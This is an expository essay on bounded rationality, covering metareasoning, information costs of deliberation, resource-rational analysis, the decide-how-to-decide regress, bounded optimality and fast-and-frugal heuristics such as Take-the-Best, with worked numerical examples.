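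Valuing every possible sequence of computations would take far longer than most decisions allow. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), used a shortcut called the single-step assumption, under which a program values each computation as if it were the last before the program acts. Their program MGSS* used it to choose which positions to examine in the board game Othello. MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, which skips lines of play that can't affect the result. It examined significantly fewer positions, and both programs scored positions with the same formula, so its advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

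Russell and Wefald also showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". For example, suppose the earlier gamble instead pays 100 only if two independent claims both hold, each with probability 40 per cent. The chance of both is 16 per cent, so the gamble is worth 16, compared with the sure 50.

If the agent checks one claim and finds it false, the gamble is worthless. If the claim is true, the gamble is worth 40, still less than the sure 50. The agent takes the 50 either way, so checking one claim never changes its choice. An agent that values each check as if it were the last will therefore pay nothing to check either claim. Yet checking both has a 16 per cent chance of showing that the gamble is certain to pay 100, which raises the expected payoff to 0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 50 = 58, a gain of 8.

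The agent can save effort by checking the second claim only if the first one holds. It then makes 1.4 checks on average. If each check reduces the payoff by 3, this plan gains 3.8 on average, compared with 2 for always checking both claims and 0 for the agent that looks one step ahead.

An agent can avoid the error by planning all its thinking in advance, but the number of situations to plan for grows quickly. If each claim may be unchecked, confirmed or refuted, ten claims give 3^10 = 59,049 possible states of knowledge, and thirty give about 2 × 10^14. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies have been limited to one-step or approximate solutions, or to small problems. A rough estimate may still be good enough, as it was in Othello. But a program that thinks too little because it looks only one step ahead isn't yet rational in Good's sense, even if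 it subtracts every cost correctly.

### Charging for information

Russell and Wefald assigned penalties to individual steps of a particular program. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) proposed a more abstract measure, which penalizes an agent according to how far deliberation moves it from what it would have done without thinking.

Ortega and colleagues derived the cost of deliberation from a model of search. An agent draws options at random until it hits one in a target set. If a share p of the options belong to the set, it needs 1/p draws on average. The group wanted the costs of successive steps to add up, so that narrowing a thousand options to a hundred and then to ten has the same total cost as narrowing them straight to ten. Only a logarithm has this property, so they set the cost of hitting the target at (1/β) × log(1/p). The number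 β sets the exchange rate between information and utility, and a higher β lowers the cost of deliberation.

Before deliberating, the agent would choose each option x with some probability Q(x), which reflects habit or earlier experience. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities P(x). The best new probabilities maximise

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the information cost, which is zero if P equals Q and grows as the two move apart. Ortega and colleagues call the whole quantity free energy because it has the same form as free energy in physics. It is largest when the probability of each act is proportional to the act's prior probability times exp(β × utility).

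With two acts of utility 1 and 0 and equal priors, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, and an agent with β = 5 does so 99.3 per cent of the time. As β rises further, the agent approaches perfect rationality, and at β = 0 it follows its prior. Priors matter most when β is low and thinking uses up a lot of utility. If habit gives the better act a prior probability of only 10 per cent, the agent with β = 1 picks it 23 per cent of the time, while the agent with β = 5 picks it 94 per cent of the time.

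The best policy includes some mistakes. At β = 1, an agent that always chose the better act would gain a utility of 1 but incur an information cost of 0.69, leaving 0.31. An agent that tossed a coin would have an expected utility of 0.5 and no information cost. The best policy errs 27 per cent of the time, with an expected utility of 0.73 and an information cost of 0.11, leaving 0.62. Removing the remaining errors would add 0.27 to the expected utility but 0.58 to the information cost.

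A version of Simon's satisficing produces the same probabilities. The agent draws an act at random according to its prior. It always accepts an act with the highest possible utility, and the further an act falls short of that, the less likely the agent is to accept it. If it rejects the act, it draws again. At β = 1 it would accept the act worth 0 about 37 per cent of the times it drew it, and at β = 5 less than 1 per cent. Ortega and colleagues simulated such an agent with a million options. Its utility rose quickly at first and then more slowly as it inspected more of them. They point out that its performance depends on the share of options that are good, and that adding more options in the same proportions makes no difference.

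Ortega and colleagues reject metareasoning as a formal solution because working out what resources thinking will use itself uses resources. Their agent tries to maximise its utility and runs out of resources at a moment it can't predict. An observer can then describe its choice as a trade-off between utility and information, although the agent never made that trade-off. This reading is closer to Friedman's "as if" than to Good's recommendation.

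The information-theoretic approach is elegant, but it uses a single number to represent every limit on time, memory and energy. Two agents can reduce uncertainty by the same amount with very different amounts of work. Finding one name in a list of 1,000 takes about 500 comparisons on average when searching from the top, but at most 10 if the list is in alphabetical order and the searcher repeatedly halves it. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, use this contrast to argue that costs depend on the process. They generalise the theory to many possible cost functions and treat the information-theoretic one as a special case. The information-theoretic cost may serve as a baseline when nothing is known about how the agent decides, but a psychologist who wants to predict how long people will take, or where they will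 go wrong, needs an account of their methods.

### Resource-rational analysis

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a research method for psychology that takes account of the resources thinking uses. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any behaviour, so Lieder and Griffiths narrow the possibilities by assuming that the mind makes good use of what it has. The researcher first states the problem that a mental ability solves, then proposes a set of strategies the mind could run and the resources each would use. The researcher then finds the strategy that best balances accuracy against resource use, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and tries again. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as reasoning with strategies that make the best possible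 use of the mind's limited resources, a definition he adapted from Russell and Subramanian's work on programs.

The method can make apparent mistakes look sensible. People who have learned that one option is right 70 per cent of the time often choose it only about 70 per cent of the time. They are then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing it would make them right 70 per cent of the time. Someone would behave this way if they imagined a single outcome, sampled in proportion to its probability, and acted on it. In "One and Done?" (2014), Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked how many such samples a person should draw if each takes time.

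A simple case gives the flavour of their argument. Suppose a person makes many choices between two options, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Always choosing the likelier option would make her right 75 per cent of the time. Drawing samples and following the majority comes surprisingly close:

| Samples per choice | Share of right choices | Right choices per 100 units of time |
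|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 4.8 |

The last column assumes that drawing a sample takes one unit of time and carrying out a choice takes ten. The person then gets more choices right in a day by deciding on one sample. Three samples become worthwhile only if carrying out the choice takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and his co-authors reached the same general conclusion, that under reasonable assumptions about the time required, very few samples may be the best policy over a long run of decisions. Their calculation doesn't show whether people use few samples for that reason. It also applies only when another decision is waiting, and someone choosing whether to have an operation gains nothing by getting to the next decision sooner.

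### Testing whether people economise on thought

Researchers can vary how much people lose by thinking longer and observe what they do. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Goodman did this in 2018 with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on top of Everest may start from 100 degrees and not come down far enough towards the true figure, about 70. On a resource-rational account, people adjust their first guess step by step and stop when another step isn't worth the effort, whereas psychologists had usually taken anchoring as a sign of irrationality.

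Suppose a person's first guess is 40 units off and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. The first adjustment removes 10 units and the second removes 7.5. If each unit of error costs one cent and each adjustment costs two cents, she should adjust six times and finish about 7 units off. If each adjustment costs five cents, she should stop after three, about 17 units off. If the price of error then doubled to two cents per unit, she should make two more adjustments. The bias toward the first guess should therefore grow when time becomes more expensive and shrink when errors become more expensive.

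The 2018 experiments used an estimation task that controlled what participants knew and let them spend as much time as they liked. The experimenters varied the cost of time and the cost of error independently. In both experiments, people adjusted less from the starting number when the cost of time was high and more when the cost of error was high, whether they had produced that number themselves or received it from the experimenters. This is strong evidence against the idea that anchoring is a fixed defect. It is weaker evidence that people find the best balance between time and error, since a satisficer who raises her aspiration level when the cost of error rises would also adjust more.

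Planning allows a more detailed comparison, because the order in which people consider things can reveal which strategy they are using. In "Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning" (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues asked participants to plan routes through a small network whose locations hid gains and losses. Participants clicked on a location to reveal what it held, so their clicks recorded what they had considered and in what order. The researchers computed the best planning strategy from a model that subtracts a penalty for each location considered, and compared it with familiar heuristics such as best-first search, which keeps exploring whichever route looks most promising so far.

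Best-first search was nearly optimal in some networks and poor in others. If the first stops on each route hold a euro or two and the last stops hold up to a hundred, for example, the first stops reveal almost nothing about which route is best, so a good planner looks at the last stops first. Participants changed their strategies with the network, in a pattern that broadly matched the optimal model and that no single heuristic could reproduce. This supports resource rationality better than the anchoring result does, because the model had to predict what people would look at as well as how much. But people also departed from the model systematically, and Callaway and colleagues suggested that further cognitive limits, not yet identified, might be responsible.

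Clicking on a location is only a stand-in for thinking about it. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) object in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that experiments of this type mainly study how people gather outside information, and reveal less about how they allocate mental effort. The researchers turned to language models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they could inspect the written reasoning.

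Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 problems to four models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each problem listed between 3 and 16 switches and a series of trials and their outcomes. Two of the switches determined the outcome through a known logical rule, and the model had to find them. It could test the pairs of switches one at a time against all the trials. Or it could go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial ruled out, which means keeping track of all the surviving pairs. A fifth model classified the written reasoning and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test responses.

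With few switches, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of switches grew, they used elimination more often. They used it less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", and Alibaba's models then hardly used it. Elimination is less useful under that rule. Suppose 8 of 16 switches are on in a trial with a positive outcome. That leaves 28 of the 120 pairs possible if the rule is "both are on", but 64 if it is "exactly one is on".

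Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving effort. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that the models' methods vary with the problem, often in a sensible direction. The statistical model that best predicted the choice of method used the number of possible pairs and the number of trials. Its pseudo-R² was only 0.16, where 0 would mean that these factors did not improve the prediction. More importantly, nobody set or measured the effort that either method required, so the study can't establish that the models chose the one that required less. The models could have learned the habit of elimination from worked solutions in their training data. Hu and colleagues allow that longer reasoning may reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

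### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

If a researcher can choose the costs freely, any behaviour can come out as rational. A man who spends ten minutes choosing a breakfast cereal and ten seconds choosing a pension has made the best use of his resources if the researcher assigns a high enough cost to thinking about pensions. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can construct, for any policy, an objective that the policy maximises. We therefore learn nothing from calling behaviour optimal until we know where the objective came from.

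If the cost of thinking must stay fixed from one case to the next, it can explain fewer choices. Suppose a woman declines to think about the first gamble above, where thinking would have gained her 20. The researcher infers that thinking costs her at least 20. The next day she puts the same effort into a question where it could gain her at most 10. If the cost is fixed, one of these decisions was a mistake. The researcher can save the theory by supposing that she was tired on the first day, but that only adjusts the cost to fit her choices. Unidentified limits might explain the deviations in the planning study, but they too risk being adjustments made to fit the data unless someone finds separate evidence for them.

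Defenders of the approach reply that researchers can measure costs before they look at the behaviour in question. Horvitz worked with intensive-care doctors and pathologists to establish how they valued speed, accuracy and clear explanations, and he did this to control a program's reasoning, not to explain anyone's behaviour. In the anchoring experiments, the experimenters set the costs themselves. Andrew Westbrook, Deanna Kester and Todd Braver measured the cost of mental effort in 2013 by offering people a choice between a demanding memory task and an easier one that paid less. The extra money someone needs before she will take the harder task is the price she puts on its difficulty. A researcher could then test whether that price predicts how long the same person will think about something else.

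A related method infers a person's limits from part of her behaviour and uses them to predict the rest. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled an agent that forgets some of what it has seen but acts sensibly on what it remembers. From fewer than 100 observed steps in a simulated maze, their program worked out how fast the agent's memory decayed, which shows that behaviour can sometimes identify a limit. But the agents were simulated, and the researchers had given the program the general form of the forgetting, so it only had to estimate the strength. A researcher who assumed the wrong form for a real person could get a precise estimate of a limit that person doesn't have.

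Gigerenzer (2004) shares Simon's doubt about how anyone would find the optimum, and argues that in most natural situations no mind or machine could compute it. This is a serious difficulty for a recommendation like Good's, but a descriptive theory can partly avoid it. Years of practice or natural selection may have shaped a strategy to suit its user without anyone working out that it was best. The researcher still has to compute the optimum to know what the theory predicts, so most of the exact tests so far use small laboratory problems. Even if people come close to the optimum in a network of a dozen locations, they may not do so when they plan a career.

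## The view that the program, not the act, should be judged

Someone who follows Good's advice has to decide how long to think, and making that decision takes time too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could name a sum at once or first work through a planning method. If she knows several methods, she could start by comparing them, and before that she could decide how much effort to put into the comparison. Good's principle applies to each of these decisions, so it provides no point at which she should stop deliberating.

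### The regress

Conlisk's survey for economists, *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), sets out the difficulty in symbols. Let P be the original problem of finding the best decision, and let F turn any problem into one that also accounts for the effort of solving it. Then F(P) is the problem of how much effort to spend on approximating the best decision. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which F(P) leaves out, so we need F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk also asks why someone who cannot find the optimum in P should be able to find it in F(P), which is often more complicated. In 1954, Savage had considered treating calculation as an act, but suspected that it would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

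Conlisk advised economists to stop at F(P) anyway, because the later problems seemed too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. This advice can be defended when little is at stake. In the search for offers worth between 0 and 1, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 comes within 0.05 of the best result. A searcher whose threshold is already in that range can gain at most 0.05 by calculating the exact threshold, and no more than that by deciding how carefully to calculate it. But she has to judge that her threshold is in the range, and checking that judgement returns her to the regress. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) observes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and takes the problem to be explaining why stopping there is rational.

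### Lipman's way of closing it

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that the regress does no harm to a model of a limited agent. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number determines which option is better, but the agent can't tell which by looking at it.

An economist who wants to model this agent starts with the two options. The agent is unsure about the number, so the economist adds ways of finding out, such as testing it on a computer. The agent may also be unsure how long the test would take, so the economist adds ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each round of new options can create new uncertainty, which leads to more options. Lipman looked for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the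 agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. With such a set, the economist can model the agent as taking whichever option it perceives as best.

Lipman proved that a fixed point exists under two main conditions. First, adding options must not change the agent's view of the earlier ones. This is reasonable because the agent had the added options all along, and only the economist's model is changing. Second, there must be a limit on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can draw on in one computation. The limit can be infinite, but it must be the same at every level. Without such a limit, each set of possible states would add a computation that reveals whether the true state is in that set. Since a collection has more subsets than members, the options would always outnumber the states in any description of the agent's uncertainty about them.

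The economist may need more levels than those numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A plan could use a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and continue upward for as long as the agent keeps thinking. No numbered level contains this plan, so Lipman extended the construction beyond all of them, to transfinite levels. The numbered levels are enough if every plan has a bounded number of steps, and every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. An agent with a deadline and a finite memory plausibly meets these conditions.

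Lipman's result shows that economists aren't being inconsistent when they describe an agent as limited and also as choosing optimally within its limits. It is much less helpful to someone deciding how long to think, because the economist, not the agent, goes through the levels, and Lipman's proof doesn't show how to construct the set of options. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given. If the agent is sure, for no good reason, that the 500-digit number isn't prime, taking the prize counts as optimal.

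Thorstad objects that the computation needed to solve these problems grows quickly from level to level, while the benefit of going further soon shrinks. He therefore doubts that a problem reached after infinitely many levels has much to do with the one a limited agent faces. His objection counts against using the fixed point as a standard for real agents, though it doesn't challenge Lipman's proof.

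### From acts to programs

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to judge the agent's program by everything that happens when its machine runs it. They distinguished four notions of rationality, which are easiest to tell apart in a chess game with a clock:

- *Perfect rationality.* The agent instantly makes the move with the highest expected utility.
- *Calculative rationality.* The agent eventually produces the move that was best when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long, so it will have lost on time.
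- *Metalevel rationality.* For each move, the agent carries out the computations that lead to the best result within the time limit. Selecting those computations also takes time, which this notion ignores.
- *Bounded optimality.* The agent runs the program that does best, on average, of all the programs its machine can run.

Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, though they acknowledge he may have meant something else. They credit Horvitz with an early use of the term "bounded optimality" in 1987.

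Their definition requires a machine M, the set L of all programs M can run, and a set E of environments with a probability for each. It also requires a utility function, which the designer supplies. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the expected utility of the whole course of events that follows when M runs l. The bounded-optimal program is the one that maximises this value:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

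This definition doesn't need a separate penalty for time spent thinking. If a chess program spends a minute deciding how long to think, that minute comes off its clock, and its results are worse if the minute was wasted. The same is true of time spent deciding how long to spend on that decision, and of every level above it, so comparing whole programs accounts for all the levels. The agent has to run its program but doesn't have to choose it.

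A machine with finite memory always has a best program, because it can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian imagine a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. There are 2^(2^26) ways to fill it, a number with some 20 million digits. Most of the resulting programs don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score in tournaments against a given group of grandmasters.

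Which program is best depends heavily on the set of environments. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, consider an agent that wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If the number is fixed in advance and happens to be prime, the best program simply prints "prime" and stops, because it gives the right answer without the computation a real primality test needs. To exclude such lucky programs, we have to judge a program over a range of numbers it might meet. We then have to justify the choice of range, since a program that is best for small numbers may perform very badly on large ones.

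### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian worked through a small case with three decision rules. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A program is a sequence of these rules. A deadline arrives at some moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The agent then acts on the best answer it has finished, or gets nothing if it has none.

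If the agent runs the quick rule and then the medium one, it has the quick answer after 2 seconds and the medium answer after 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence does better, although the medium rule alone does equally well. The table compares several programs on this machine and on one twice as fast.

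| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Medium | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Medium, then slow | 0.250 | 0.455 |

The slow rule alone is a poor program for the original machine but one of the best for the faster one, so we can't assess a program without knowing the hardware. Running the medium rule and then the slow one is among the best programs on both machines. Adding a better rule at the end of a sequence never makes the program worse here, because the agent keeps the answer it already has. If the quick rule's answer were worth 0.3, running the quick rule and then the medium one would be worth 0.30 on the original machine, more than any single rule.

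Russell and Subramanian ran a more realistic simulation of a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine can reject a letter it hasn't read. The designer could choose among 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The sequence also coped better when the intervals between letters became more variable, because it usually had some answer ready when the next letter arrived early.

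### Optimal up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is very hard to prove for more complicated programs, because a rival program might do slightly better by saving a few instructions. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor k would let it do at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. The same k must work in every sufficiently complex environment.

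They used this property to deal with unknown deadlines. Suppose an agent has a method that works well only if the agent knows in advance how long it can run the method. The agent can run it with a time limit of 1 second, start again with a limit of 2, then 4, then 8, and keep the latest finished result. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, the 8-second run is unfinished, so the agent has to use the result of the 4-second run. If it had known the deadline, it could have spent nearly 15 seconds on a single run. A machine 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 times as fast would make up the loss.

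If the deadline comes just before 31 seconds, the agent has the result of the run of length 8, and the ratio is 3.875. The ratio approaches 4 for later deadlines but never reaches it. If each limit were r times the one before, the ratio would approach r²/(r − 1), which is smallest when r is 2. Tripling the limit each time could require a machine up to 4.5 times as fast.

With the three rules, the best program is to do nothing if the limit is 1 second, run the quick rule if it is 2 or 4 seconds, and run the slow rule if it is 8 seconds. On a machine four times as fast as the original, an agent that runs the programs for all four limits in order has the slow rule's answer after 2.75 seconds. Its expected value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The best program for the fast machine would get about 0.58, so this schedule isn't strictly optimal there.

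The schedule also has to stop at the right time. If the agent gets a warning at the deadline, it stops then. If instead each second of delay makes the result worth less, the agent has no signal to stop, so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level and have it stop when a result reaches that level. This is the threshold from Simon's theory, except that the designer calculates it. The definition also sets no limit on k, so a program that needs a machine a million times as fast still qualifies, though Russell and Subramanian say they would not be content with an enormous k.

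### When the best program looks biased

People have limited memory as well as limited speed, and the best program for a small memory can have habits that look like faults of reasoning. Halpern and colleagues describe a model by the economist Andrea Wilson in which an agent, like a juror, has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. It receives a long series of signals and must decide at a moment it can't predict. With unlimited memory, it would count the signals of each kind. But Wilson's agent is a finite automaton, a simple machine whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in.

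Wilson worked out the best automaton for a very long series of signals. Its states run in order from most confidence in one hypothesis to most confidence in the other. It changes state only in response to the strongest signal for each hypothesis, and once it reaches either end, it very rarely leaves.

A calculation with five states shows why these habits help. Suppose there are four kinds of testimony, which occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the defendant is innocent, and with the reverse probabilities if he is guilty. The juror starts in the middle state, moves one state towards the hypothesis each piece of testimony favours, and tosses a coin if she must decide while in the middle state. The table gives her error rates once she has heard so much testimony that her starting state no longer matters.

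| Testimony the juror uses | She leaves an end state at the first contrary piece | She leaves with probability 1/10 at each contrary piece |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| Only the two strongest kinds | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The strongest testimony for innocence is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty, while the weaker kind is only one and a half times as likely. With five states, the juror can't record this difference, so a weak piece of testimony for guilt can cancel a strong piece for innocence. She does better to ignore the weak kinds. In an end state, she also can't record further confirmation, so she is in the same state after two strong pieces of testimony for innocence as after two hundred. But a juror in an end state has usually heard much more for that side than she can record, so she is right not to let one contrary piece move her.

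The drawback is that she corrects some mistakes slowly. If she has wrongly settled on innocence, she needs on average 25 further pieces of testimony before she moves one state, compared with 2.5 if she left at the first contrary piece. Psychologists call the excessive weight people give to early evidence a first-impression bias. The automaton can also produce belief polarisation, in which people who hear the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. Halpern and colleagues imagine two five-state automata that start one state apart. Misleading early evidence moves one into the end state for the false hypothesis and leaves the other just short of it. When later evidence favours the true hypothesis, the first stays where it is and the second moves towards the truth. An agent that could count all the signals would reach the same conclusion whatever their order.

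These habits depend on facts that don't change. Halpern and colleagues also studied a world that occasionally switches between a good and a bad state. A risky action has a positive payoff in the good state and a negative one in the bad state, and the agent receives signals only while it takes the risk. They found a simple family of automata whose payoff approaches the best possible as the number of automaton states grows, provided that switches become rare quickly enough, though they didn't find the best automaton for this problem. In a simulation with a switch once in a thousand rounds on average, a five-state automaton got more than 0.4 per round, compared with at most 0.5 for an agent that always knew the true state of the world. An automaton in this world shouldn't be slow to leave its end states, because it has to detect changes.

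The model shows that a first-impression bias can belong to the best program for a small memory, but not that people have the bias for this reason. Halpern and colleagues derive the same two biases from a small penalty for reading each signal, which leads an agent to stop reading once it is confident enough. Experiments in changing conditions would help test the memory explanation. If people know that the facts may have changed and still hold on to early impressions as firmly as they do when the facts are fixed, they are not using the best program for their memory.

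### Can a good program produce an irrational act?

A juror with the best possible five-state program will occasionally convict an innocent man on evidence that, taken as a whole, favours him. Her verdict is still rational by Simon's definition of procedural rationality, because it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects to calling everything a procedure produces rational just because the procedure is. He describes someone looking for a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She may pass up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and then book one that barely meets her conditions. Her way of searching may be sensible, but she has most reason to take the room she rejected.

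Thorstad's other case is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Nobody has time to check every quick answer, so a rational policy for deciding when to check will let some errors through. Thorstad argues that we can approve of the policy without approving of the reasoning that led to "10 cents", and that a theory that gives both the same verdict loses this distinction.

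Bounded optimality is compatible with this. Russell and Subramanian's definition ranks programs, and it doesn't imply that each act of the best program is the best or most reasonable act. But someone who holds that *only* the program should be judged has to say more, because people often want to know whether a particular verdict was a mistake, and they can't learn that from knowing the juror's program was good.

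### Who finds the best program?

A bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to work out its own design, but a designer or some other process must. Russell and Subramanian could solve small cases. With 40 rules, they only had to consider sequences that put the rules in order of quality, but there are still 2^40 of these, about a trillion. Their method builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones and takes on the order of a million steps if the running times are 1 to 40 seconds. But it requires the probability of each possible deadline, and the number of steps grows with the total running time of the rules. John Binder showed that if a designer can learn about the deadlines only by asking for one probability at a time, the number of questions grows exponentially in the worst case.

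In "Naturalism, Tractability and the Adaptive Toolbox" (2021), Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues examined a similar problem for agents that use simple rules. Their agent has a toolbox, a limited collection of rules and a way of choosing which one to use in each situation. Each rule is quick to apply, but the researchers proved that finding a toolbox that works in enough of the situations in a given environment is intractable, even when the required level of success is minimal. They tried several plausible restrictions on the problem, and none made it tractable.

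A simpler puzzle shows how such problems become hard. Suppose an agent has room for two rules and faces six situations. Rule A works in situations 1, 2 and 3, rule B in 4, 5 and 6, and rule C in 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rule C is the best single rule, but a designer who starts with it can cover only five situations, while A and B together cover all six. The value of a rule depends on which others the agent has, so the designer can't just pick the rules that are best individually. The general version of this puzzle is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. Always adding the rule that covers the most remaining situations still guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. The toolbox problem is harder, because the designer also has to construct the rules and a way of selecting among them.

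Learning is one possible reply. Russell and Subramanian proved that if an agent learns rules nearly as good as the best ones with the same running times, and estimates their quality accurately, the program it builds from them will be nearly optimal. For example, if each rule is within 0.02 of the best and each estimate within 0.01 of the truth, the program falls short by at most 0.04. But they assumed that some method can learn such rules efficiently, that the designer knows the deadlines and running times, and that the environment stays the same. Conlisk discusses whether people could learn how much to think in a similar way. They would need a long series of problems that all deserve the same amount of thought and stay hard enough that thinking about them takes effort, and they would still have to find the right amount. These conditions may hold for someone sorting letters, but not for someone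 choosing a career.

Natural selection has had far more time than any learner, but it is also a physical process with limited resources. Earth has roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria. If each had tried a new design every hour for four billion years, they would have tested fewer than 2 × 10^44 designs, too few to cover every combination of 150 yes-or-no choices. Selection builds on partial successes rather than trying every combination, and it can find excellent designs when small improvements lead towards them. The proof by Rich and colleagues rules out a process that succeeds efficiently in *every* environment, so it is compatible with organisms that are well adapted to theirs. But it does mean that nobody can assume an organism has a near-optimal toolbox just because it evolved. Saying that organisms merely behave *as if* they had solved the problem doesn't help either. Van Rooij, Cory Wright, Johan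 Kwisthout and Todd Wareham examined five readings of that phrase in 2018 and concluded that none avoids the difficulty.

A defender can also reply that bounded optimality is a standard, not a procedure, so its definition determines which program is best whether or not anyone can work it out. A defender of perfect rationality can give the same reply. Russell and Subramanian's standard does have one clear advantage, since the machine can run the program that meets it. But being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find it. Anyone can enter the right forty-digit code into a safe, yet we don't blame a person who has no way to discover the code for leaving the safe shut.

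Bounded optimality is therefore more useful for comparing programs that a designer already has than for criticising an agent that lacks the best one. Asking instead for the best program that a designer could find with reasonable effort moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who then has to decide how much effort to spend on the search.

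## The view that simple rules are rational where they fit the environment

A designer who cannot search every possible program can still compare the few she has. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compare heuristics, which they define as rules that ignore part of the available information. They judge each rule by how well it does in a particular environment, and call it ecologically rational if it fits that environment. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes the rationality of heuristics as "ecological, not logical".

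A baseball player can catch a fly ball with a simple rule. Once the ball is high in the air, he fixes his eyes on it, starts running and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Because of the way balls fall, he ends up where the ball comes down without having estimated its speed, its spin or the wind.

Good and Horvitz defended shortcuts as a way to save time and effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that in some environments a person who used more information would judge less accurately, even if gathering and processing the information took no time or effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. If they are right, many psychologists were wrong to assume that heuristics are always second best, an assumption that spread after Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used puzzles such as the Linda problem to show that heuristics can lead people into error.

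### Take-the-Best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked how someone could decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants without knowing the figures. The person may know other facts that tend to go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call such a fact a cue. A cue's validity is how often it correctly indicates the larger city in pairs where only one city has it. Among the 83 German cities that then had more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a top-division team was the larger one in 87 per cent of such pairs, so the football cue has a validity of 0.87.

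Their rule is called Take-the-Best. If the person has heard of only one of the two cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of both, she goes through three steps:

- *Search rule.* Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
- *Stopping rule.* Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
- *Decision rule.* Choose the city that has it.

If no cue separates the cities, she guesses. The table gives the cues for three cities.

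| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| Top football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity railway | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | yes |
| One-letter number plate | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes |
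| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no |

Hamburg and Cologne match on the first four cues. The fifth separates them, because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not. She stops there and correctly answers Hamburg, which had about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 950,000. The next cue favours Cologne, but she never looks at it. Later cues cannot outweigh the first one that separates the two cities, however many of them favour the other city.

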